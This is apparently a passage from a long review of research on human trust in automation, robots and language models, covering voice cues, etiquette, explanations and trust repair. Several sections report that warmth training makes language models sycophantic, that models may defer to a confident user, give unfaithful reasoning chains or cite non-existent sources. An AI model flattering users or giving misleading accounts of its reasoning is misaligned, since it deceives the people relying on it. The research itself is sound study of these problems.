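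Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested whether human features help only when they carry information. They analysed data from 93 students who identified 96 ships through a simulated periscope. An automated adviser called SAM was right half the time. It appeared either as a human-like robot or as a camera lens, and had one of three voices:

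- **Monotone:** the voice did not rise or fall.
- **Meaningless:** the voice rose and fell at random.
- **Meaningful:** the voice fell when SAM was right, and rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

The researchers measured how well participants told right advice from wrong using a statistic called d′, which is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. It averaged 2.06 with the monotone voice, 2.16 with the meaningless one and 4.54 with the meaningful one. For someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, a d′ of 2.06 means accepting 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice, and a d′ of 4.54 means accepting about 99% and 1%.

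Participants found the meaningless voice more human-like than the monotone, but it did not help them. SAM's appearance made no difference either, but this is weaker evidence because participants who saw only one version rated the robot and the lens as equally human-like. The large benefit of the meaningful voice is unsurprising, because its tone revealed every error and only this group learned beforehand what the tones meant. A coloured light with the same instructions might have worked as well, so the experiment shows the value of an accurate confidence signal more than that of a human voice.

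### Machine etiquette

A machine can be considerate or rude without a face or a voice. In an early experiment, 16 people, some of them pilots, flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated aid advised them on engine faults. The aid was right on either six or eight of every ten faults. The polite version gave five seconds' warning, stayed silent if the person was already making the right check, and waited for them to finish before suggesting another. The rude version interrupted without warning and urged people on to the next check too soon.

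Politeness raised both trust and the number of correct diagnoses. People using a polite aid that was right 60% of the time did almost as well as people using a rude one that was right 80% of the time. Part of the extra trust may have been justified, since people achieved more with the polite aid. But the rude aid's badly timed messages may have made the difference by distracting people, rather than by suggesting a lack of regard for them. The researchers also gave four other people general reminders that either interrupted them or did not, and found no significant difference, but four people are too few to rule out an effect of interruption.

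*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which bad etiquette from automated aids made people rely on them more. The aids were right 60% or 80% of the time. Some only analysed information, while others also recommended a decision. The increased reliance improved people's performance with the most capable version. Bad etiquette also increased their workload and lowered their confidence in themselves.

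This result fits Lee's finding that people weigh trust in automation against confidence in their own skill. A nagging aid could make someone doubt herself and so hand over more work, even if she likes the aid less. Designers therefore can't assume that people will rely more on a polite aid than on a rude one.

### Performance compared with other attributes

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* to compare how trust relates to a robot's performance and to its other attributes, such as personality, closeness and human-likeness. They analysed correlations and experiments separately. For experiments, they measured the difference between two groups' average trust in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary.

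| What varied | Average correlation with trust | Average difference in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Other attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |

In the experiments, a robot's performance and its other attributes both had sizeable effects on trust, whereas the correlations suggest that other attributes hardly matter. Changing performance made a difference of 0.71 standard deviations, which means that about 76% of people in the higher-trust group trust the robot more than the average person in the other group does. Changing other attributes made a difference of 0.47, for which the figure is about 68%.

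The effect sizes are hard to compare because they depend on how much each experimenter changed. An experiment that cuts reliability from 90% to 80% might find a smaller effect than one that replaces a box on wheels with a friendly humanoid, even if reliability matters more in general. Two experiments are also very few, as Hancock and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the studies measured trust with a single rating after the interaction, so the averages provide little evidence about reliance.

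Other attributes also have considerable weight in later figures. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) reports that a 2021 update of the meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found correlations with trust of 0.60 for performance and 0.45 for other attributes. These figures should be treated with some caution because Kalluri says the update covers 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The other attributes include transparency and predictability, which help people foresee errors and so belong at least partly to the informational channel.

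Performance is usually the strongest influence on trust in this research, but features unrelated to performance can have a larger effect. In *Brains or Beauty*, which used virtual agents that answered questions, an agent's attractiveness affected people's ratings of trust and accuracy more than its reliability did.

### The argument against trusting warmth

A sceptic could argue that these other influences are mistakes:

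1. Trust should match trustworthiness.
2. A signal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy systems send it more often than untrustworthy ones.
3. Developers can make any system produce warmth and apologies at will.
4. Warmth and apologies should therefore not change how far people trust a system.

Bayes' rule makes the second premise precise. Let p be the probability that a system is trustworthy before the signal arrives, a the chance that a trustworthy system sends the signal, and b the chance that an untrustworthy one does. After the signal:

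probability that the system is trustworthy = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The likelihood ratio is a ÷ b. Suppose a principal thinks a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, so p is 0.5. If 95% of trustworthy systems and 95% of untrustworthy ones are warm, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing warmth leaves her probability at 0.5.

Suppose the system discloses an error without prompting. If 80% of candid systems and 20% of uncandid ones would do this, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability that the system is candid rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it instead stays silent about an error that she later finds, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2. These figures are invented, and disclosure would be weaker evidence if developers learned to imitate candour. If 60% of uncandid systems disclosed errors unprompted, a disclosure would raise the probability only to 0.57.

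Candour is also different from competence. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes models of trust that separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate. When the accountant's program discloses its first mistake, she should become more confident in its candour but expect it to succeed less often, because she has learned that it makes mistakes and that it may tell her about them.

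### Does the argument hold?

Goodwill can keep someone using a system long enough to learn how good it is, a benefit the first premise leaves out. In the earlier example, one in ten new users would abandon a 90%-reliable invoice program because its first answer was wrong. If a friendly manner persuaded them to stay unless the second answer was also wrong, only about one in a hundred would leave after two answers.

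But this justifies patience without justifying a higher estimate of reliability. A user can lower his expectations after the first failure and still give the program another chance, preferably on invoices he checks himself. If the program is bad, a patient user will encounter more errors before he leaves. A sceptic can therefore accept that goodwill is useful while denying that it is evidence of reliability.

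The second premise follows from probability theory. The third is true of words and tone, but some relational signals are risky to fake. A company that reports its product's errors risks losing trust, as the human adviser did in the course-choosing experiment. Such a disclosure can be informative because an uncandid company has a reason to stay silent.

The wording of a disclosure costs nothing, however. A developer could train a system to confess to trivial slips while it leaves serious ones out. A disclosure is stronger evidence if it concerns a serious error that the principal can verify and would probably not have found alone. An apology for an error she has already found gives her much less to go on. (Experiments on apologies also have to separate the apology from any promise or explanation that comes with it.)

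The argument is also weaker when performance is hard to see. The college that can't check its rejections, for example, has to judge its admissions software partly by what the maker was trying to achieve. Intentions also matter when people delegate a goal and leave the method open. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) note in *The Journey or the Destination* that a drone may leave its planned route for a good reason, such as avoiding a collision. An operator who sees only the change of course can't tell a good decision from a fault.

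A sceptic can reply that warmth is no more informative when performance data is missing. If friendly and unfriendly software are equally likely to reject good applicants, the college learns nothing from friendliness. It would do better to ask how the maker earns its money, whether outsiders can inspect the software, and what happens to the maker if it conceals a fault. Mirsky and colleagues point to mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies rules that make honest reporting in people's interest. A simple attempt at such a rule would be a contract that charges the maker a small amount for each error it reports and a large amount for each one it hides.

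If good and bad systems are equally likely to have courtesy, charm and human features, these traits are not evidence that a system can be trusted. But a principal should count candour as evidence of how the system or its maker will behave when she is not checking, if the candour can be verified and goes against the interests of whoever offers it.

### Warmth and flattery in language models

Language models make the third premise more plausible than it was for earlier machines, because they can produce fluent, sympathetic replies on any subject. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a model's confidence, warmth and apparent empathy may be unrelated to its competence, and can encourage people to delegate without evidence that they should.

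Warmth may even be a sign of lower reliability. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The instructions for making answers warmer called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. Reliability fell even though they also required every factual detail to stay the same.

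Warmth could be evidence against reliability, with a likelihood ratio below 1. If 40% of reliable models and 60% of unreliable ones were warm, then by Bayes' rule, learning that a model was warm should lower the probability that it is reliable from 0.5 to 0.4. But the study concerns the effect of warmth training on a given model. It doesn't show that warm products on the market are worse than cold ones, because the companies with the most capable models might also work hardest to make them pleasant.

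Flattery is particularly likely to mislead people who judge a system by whether it agrees with them. Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 66 questions in 100. If the developer then makes the model adopt the user's answer in half of their disagreements, they will agree on 83, but the model's accuracy will fall to 80%. To a user who didn't know the right answers, the model would seem better than before, even though it would correct only half as many of her mistakes.

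Making people suspicious of a flattering chatbot may not protect them. The 2026 experiment *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that labels changed how people saw such chatbots without reducing the chatbots' influence. Someone could therefore report less trust after a warning and still follow the same bad advice.

Good impressions don't always lead to reliance. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* describes a study in which people questioned an agent based on a GPT language model about moral problems. The agent appeared as either a human-like robot or a web page. People rated both versions highly for moral competence and trustworthiness but had little intention of relying on them, and they criticised the agent for failing to justify its judgements.

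Mirsky and colleagues report that, over longer periods, people who choose to use chatbots more heavily also tend to be more dependent on them. This doesn't establish that heavy use causes dependence, because people who already feel dependent may choose to use chatbots more.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers have published norms that address these problems. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies, to express no more and no less confidence than it has, and to volunteer information that users would probably want. Anthropic also asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. For example, someone who needs a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but not if they want to become a better programmer.

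OpenAI sets out similar norms in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. It asks models to be honest, express uncertainty where it matters and avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither company forbids warmth. Anthropic allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Publishing a norm takes little effort, so publication alone is weak evidence that a model will follow it. A published norm is mainly useful because it gives users something definite to test. To test whether a model defers to a user's confidence, for example, an accountant could misclassify 30 invoices on purpose and ask the model to review them, first without comment and then in a new conversation after saying she is sure they are right. If it corrects 27 the first time and 15 the second, it is deferring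 to her confidence.

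## Explanations as evidence and as reassurance

An explanation can affect trust through both the informational and relational channels. Suppose the accountant's program files an invoice under repairs, with the explanation that the work restored an old boiler. She can check the explanation against the invoice to get evidence about this classification. But the explanation may also make the program seem open and careful, even if she never opens the invoice.

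There are three main kinds of explanation.

| Kind | What the accountant might read | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one output | "Repairs, because the work restored an old boiler" | Check this classification |
| How the system works | "Compares each invoice with the firm's earlier ones" | Expect trouble with new kinds of purchase |
| Why the system tends to err | "Confuses repairs with replacements on brief invoices" | Check the brief invoices herself |

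If she does none of these things, any extra trust she has in the program comes from its giving an explanation at all. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people may think an AI system trustworthy simply because it gives explanations.

Understanding a system better does not always change how people use it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

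### Reasons for a system's errors

In three studies from *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. With advice from an automated aid, the students had to decide whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier.

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust. The same kind of explanation can therefore correct undertrust in a reliable aid and cause overtrust in an unreliable one.

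Unlike an apology or a denial, an explanation of past errors can help people predict future ones. Suppose an aid for spotting soldiers in slides mistakes shadows for soldiers. It is right on 95% of clear slides and 55% of shadowy ones, while a student working alone is right on 75% of both. If half the slides are shadowy, she can reach 85% by following the aid on the clear slides and judging the shadowy ones herself. If the explanation merely reassures her and she follows the aid on every slide, she will be right 75% of the time, the same as working alone.

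A rise in overall reliance doesn't show which of these has happened. To find out, researchers would have to compare reliance on the slides where the stated reason applies with reliance on the rest.

### Explanations and joint accuracy

When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they get better at spotting its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI had this advantage in early experiments on explanations. Those experiments had seemed to confirm many researchers' hope that giving reasons for individual outputs would help people spot an AI's mistakes. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

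Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or sentences in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

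On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

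Accuracy can stay stable even when people accept many more of the AI's errors. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set, so a rise of one percentage point in acceptance of its right answers offsets a rise of about five points in acceptance of its wrong ones. A principal for whom errors are harmful could be much worse off with the explanations, even though average accuracy hardly changed.

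Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes on their own, and so learned to rely on the AI less.

They also tried an adaptive design that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This is understandable, because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so someone who became more sceptical of all 25 would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

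### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim and colleagues tested the effect on 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources.

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Each feature made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

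People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions might have made people doubt the answers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that people could not easily check, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but lacked the expertise for the problems. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the reported accuracy figures.

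| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full chain of reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

All four kinds of explanation raised acceptance of right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose slightly with the full reasoning and the one-sided argument, barely changed with the summary, and fell with the two-sided arguments. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so all the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

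In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning and people who saw arguments for both sides judged answers equally well, with 60.4% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Those who saw the reasoning accepted more wrong answers, while those who saw both sides rejected more right ones, so the better choice depends on which mistake does more harm. These figures do not support the sharp contrast that Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

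A third experiment found a clear benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with a language model's answers, six of which were right. People agreed with 62.5% of the right answers when they saw only the answer, and with 89.2% when they also saw the model's explanation. On the questions the model got wrong, explanations raised the share that people answered correctly from 27.5% to 47.5%.

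Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the 60% people would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. But people still missed more than half of the questions the model got wrong.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles in which people had to identify a missing panel. In one study, 27 people answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. In a separate study, people who saw a language model's explanations solved only 16.2% of the puzzles that the model got wrong. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

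These results might differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could check a factual claim this way only if they had a source, and Palod and colleagues chose people who could not solve the problems.

But this can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations made people worse at handling the AI's errors. The quality of the explanations may also matter. Bansal and colleagues used expert-written arguments of at most two sentences. When Cohen and colleagues tried the same expert explanations, people reached 55.5% accuracy, compared with 72.5% when they saw the language model's own explanations. Each group had only 20 people, so this result needs to be replicated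 before anyone relies on it.

### When trust rises and the system stays the same

Persuasive explanations can make wrong answers seem almost as trustworthy as right ones. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI's answers from 1 to 7 and to say what they based each rating on. About 65% of the ratings were based on the explanation. These averaged 4.53 for wrong answers with persuasive explanations and 4.59 for right answers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ratings based on people's own knowledge averaged 4.47 for the wrong answers and 5.76 for the right ones.

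This doesn't show that people would judge better if they ignored explanations. They probably used their own knowledge mainly when they had some, and those who relied on the explanation may have had nothing else to judge by. The study also measured trust ratings, not whether people acted on the answers.

The *CRiDiT* testbed, described in September 2026, offers a more direct but much weaker comparison of trust with trustworthiness. Fifteen people worked with a chatbot on hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 steps in total. At each step, the testbed calculated a trust score from the person's ratings and their decision to accept or reject the reply. It also calculated a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness.

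On ten of these steps, the chatbot added an explanation that gave more information without correcting anything. The human trust score rose on seven of the ten, while the chatbot's score rose on none. The chatbot's score could not have risen, because it was based on hidden observers marking events as good or bad, and the design treated this kind of explanation as no new evidence. The score therefore reflects the researchers' rules and judgements more than any measurement of the chatbot's answers, so the difference between the two scores doesn't establish that the explanations reassured people without any improvement in the chatbot.

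The human responses were real, but ten steps are very few, and the observers chose when to intervene. Eight of their 21 interventions came soon after a fall in human trust, which might have recovered anyway.

The chatbot's score rose after all nine corrections, but human trust rose after only five and fell after three. *CRiDiT* suggests that a correction can reveal a flaw the person had missed. If so, a principal who judges a chatbot by how its replies make her feel may prefer one that explains its mistakes to one that fixes them.

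### A test for informative explanations

An explanation gives a principal reason to trust an output more only if the explanation would have looked different had the output been wrong. This test applies the likelihood ratio again, this time to a single answer.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a similar requirement for AI agents, which is that every important choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. For example, an agent merging two versions of a file might report that it kept the newer one because the older one still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. Its supervisor can look at the older version and see whether that is true. An agent could invent such a reason, but an invented reason can fail a check, whereas "I kept the better version" gives the supervisor nothing to check. (Lumbroso illustrates the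 idea mostly with projects from his own work, so its benefits remain untested.)

A **cited source** can pass the test if the principal opens it. Suppose the accountant's program is right on 84% of invoices and links each classification to a tax rule. The linked rule supports 90% of the right classifications and 20% of the wrong ones. If she reads the rule and it supports the classification, the probability that the program is right rises from 84% to 96%. If it does not, the probability falls to 40%.

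If she only notices the link, it stays at 84%, because every classification has one. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the sources in a language model's answers. They also point out that models sometimes cite inaccurate or non-existent sources, which would mislead a reader who only glances at the link but warn one who tries to open it.

A fluent rationale usually fails as evidence. If the program can write an equally convincing paragraph for any category, the paragraph leaves the probability at 84%, however much she likes it. It becomes useful when it contains a claim she can check, such as that the invoice describes a restored boiler. A fluent rationale may be only what Lumbroso calls legible, meaning that someone else can read it. Lumbroso distinguishes legible reasons from contestable ones, which include what would overturn them, and verifiable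 ones, which can be checked against what the agent does.

A **visible chain of reasoning** helps some readers detect a wrong answer but not others. A wrong answer to a tax calculation normally comes from a false step or assumption, so someone who can check every step will usually find the error. Someone who can't will see pages of plausible working whether the answer is right or wrong. Long chains also take time to check. If one of 40 steps is false and an accountant checks ten at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it.

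A serious objection to relying on such reasoning is that it may not be what produced the answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that chains of reasoning do not faithfully represent a model's computation, and that models can reach right answers through chains that mean nothing to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the chain instead of the chain itself.

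The objection matters much more for predicting future errors than for checking a particular answer. If every step of a tax calculation is valid and the figures match the invoice, the result is right, however the program arrived at it. But suppose the program files every invoice from one supplier under repairs because of the supplier's name, while explaining each decision by pointing to the work described. On the boiler invoice, the stated reason is true and supports the right category. When the same supplier sells the firm a new boiler, the accountant will expect the program to choose a different category, but it will file that invoice under repairs too.

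People seem to overestimate how well explanations help them predict a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

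The accountant can test whether the program follows its stated reasons without knowing how it works. She could take 20 invoices that the program filed under repairs, giving as its reason that the work restored something, and change only the description, so that each one describes a replacement. If the program still files 16 of them under repairs, its stated reason has little to do with its decisions. She can still use its reasons to check individual invoices, but she shouldn't use them to predict where it will go wrong.

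## Apologies, promises and other repair after a failure

Suppose the accountant's program files a large invoice under the wrong tax year, and she finds the mistake only after the firm has submitted its return. Her trust in the program falls. The program or its maker can respond in five main ways.

| Response | What the accountant might read or see | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry for misfiling this invoice" | She forgives the error |
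| Denial | "The supplier's form was wrong" | She blames someone else |
| Explanation of the fault | "The program mistook the delivery date for the invoice date" | She understands the cause and adjusts her expectations |
| Promise | "This will not happen again" | She expects better work in future |
| Corrective action | The maker repairs the part that reads dates | The program makes fewer errors |

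*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) links apologies to forgiving, denials to misinforming, explanations to informing and promises to forgetting, since a promise draws attention away from the past. "Misinforming" does not fit every denial, because a system that blames its error on a supplier's form may be right.

Corrective action is the only one of the five that improves the program. The others change how the accountant sees it, although a good explanation can also help her predict the next error. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *AI Apology*, which lists stating a resolve to improve and following through as separate components among the twelve that make up an apology.

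### Failures of competence and integrity

The right response may depend on the kind of failure. A competence failure comes from a lack of ability, as when a program misreads a date. An integrity failure is a breach of a rule, a promise or a limit on authority, as when a program sends clients' records to an outside company after its maker promised it never would.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2004 study of trust between people. As *Promises and Lies* (2014) describes, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks compared apologies with denials after allegations of improper behaviour. Participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either through ignorance of the rules or on purpose. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the allegation concerned competence, and a denial restored more when it concerned integrity.

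The effects differ because people draw different conclusions from an admission of error than from an admission of dishonesty. Even a competent accountant sometimes makes a mistake, so admitting to one does little harm, and the apology suggests that she will take more care. But honest accountants hardly ever falsify a return, so admitting to it once is strong evidence of dishonesty.

The distinction between the two kinds of failure seems to apply to machines too. In *Would You Trust Me Now* (2025), a robot's integrity failures damaged moral trust more, while its competence failures affected performance trust. The advice about how to respond applies much less well. Denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation after both kinds of failure. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, note that some robot studies agree with the 2004 result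 and others found the opposite.

One reason may be that a denial works only when there is some doubt about what happened. The job applicant faced only an allegation, whereas people in most robot experiments can see that the robot caused the problem. In the 2004 study, too, apologising worked better than denying if evidence of guilt emerged later. The study doesn't show which response deserves more trust, and a guilty applicant could gain from a false denial. If the accountant's program keeps logs, she should check them before deciding whether to believe a denial.

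Kox and colleagues compared errors with deliberate choices. In a military computer game, 44 students followed a partner who was supposed to steer them away from explosives. Each student played two missions, and an explosive went off just ahead in both. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because time was short. The students rated the partner from 1 to 5.

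| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Quickest route: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Quickest route: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

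After the weak-sensor explanation, the students' ratings of benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely, but their ratings of ability regained only about 38% of what they had lost. Even that rise is hard to justify, because a sensor that was too weak for one explosive will probably be too weak for the next. The students may have feared something worse, or their ratings may have risen because nothing else exploded. The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

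The other explanation made the partner seem less benevolent than the explosion alone had. It failed as a repair, but the students learned something useful from it, that the partner would put speed ahead of their safety. The results did not differ measurably between robot and human partners, although each group had only 22 people.

### Repeated failures

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested what happens when a robot keeps failing. Participants worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse to load ten boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot picked up a box, and the participant checked whether its serial number matched the one on a screen. Wrong boxes wasted time and could lead to lost points. The robot picked a wrong box three times, and each time it offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

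In an experiment with 240 participants, none of four repair strategies (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Esterwood specifies that ratings of ability and integrity never fully recovered. Denials worked worst, and the other three strategies worked about equally well. The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, so the results don't show how much each mistake or repair contributed.

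Fully restoring trust would probably not have been a good result. A participant might have begun by expecting the robot to succeed 95% of the time, and held that view as firmly as if she had already seen ten results. If the robot then chose correctly for seven boxes out of ten, she should have ended up expecting 82.5% success. If she still expected 95%, she would have ignored most of what she saw.

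Reviews of the wider literature find no strategy that reliably repairs trust. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) collected 22 studies of human-robot interaction (HRI) and counted, for each strategy, how many found that it worked.

| Strategy | Repaired trust | Did not repair trust | Damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
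| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Other studies in the review examined whether the effect depended on timing or on the type and severity of the failure. Explanations, for example, worked less well after more serious failures.

Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies that included a no-repair condition, with 3,763 participants. As Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, repair had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood called it too small to be practically meaningful. Apologies and explanations worked best. Both this result and the earlier count, in which explanations mostly failed, can be right, because a small study will often miss a small effect. Five studies might each find nothing clear even if explanations help slightly on average.

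### How much of the recovery comes from the apology?

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tracked people's trust in a robot through success, failure and apology. The 30 participants, mostly from one university, worked with a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen. In one task it delivered foam blocks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. The robot displayed a happy face after a success, but after a scripted failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

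| Average trust (0 to 100) | Delivery | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the lost trust that returned | 44% | 38% |

Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it. Ratings may have risen because participants calmed down after a minute, or because they guessed that the researchers expected a sad face to raise them. If delivery ratings would have risen by 5 points anyway, for example, the apology accounts for only 3.6 of the 8.6 points recovered. Participants also received the face, the apology and the request together, so any of them could have raised the ratings.

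Ratings of warmth and communication recovered most. In the delivery task, they returned to the high 70s, while ratings of competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Some of the communication questions asked whether the robot communicated effectively and gave appropriate feedback, so higher scores on these questions may partly be ratings of the apology itself. It is more surprising that competence ratings rose at all, since the apology contained no evidence of better deliveries.

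Participants also said whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After one failure 90% would, but after two only 63% would. These answers are closer to reliance than a trust rating is, but participants had nothing to lose by saying yes.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and did include a comparison group. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that refused to help at a critical moment. Half read only that the robot was busy. The other half read that it first had to help someone leave the building, which was true, although the players could not see that person. The robot returned after 30 seconds.

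On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. The explanation made little difference at first, but by the end of the game average trust was 7.9 in the group that received it and 6.2 in the other. A single measurement straight after the refusal would have missed the benefit.

The result was weaker on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanation helped because only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size. The players also could not check the explanation during the game, so a false one might have worked just as well.

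### What people choose and what they prefer

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) studied choices as well as ratings. In a simulated hospital, participants decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded on 75% of the deliveries it made alone. After each failure, participants saw one of four kinds of message.

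The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from observable behaviour. Here the hidden state was high or low trust, and the behaviour was the decision to send the robot. The table shows the model's estimates of what happened to trust after a failure.

| Message | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, usually with a fix | 74% | 10% |
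| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

Denials were best at keeping trust high, and long explanations were best at restoring it. But a successful delivery turned low trust into high trust 21% of the time, about twice as often as the best message did. The estimates come from only 16 people, and every failure came with a message, so the study can't show whether any of the messages worked better than no message.

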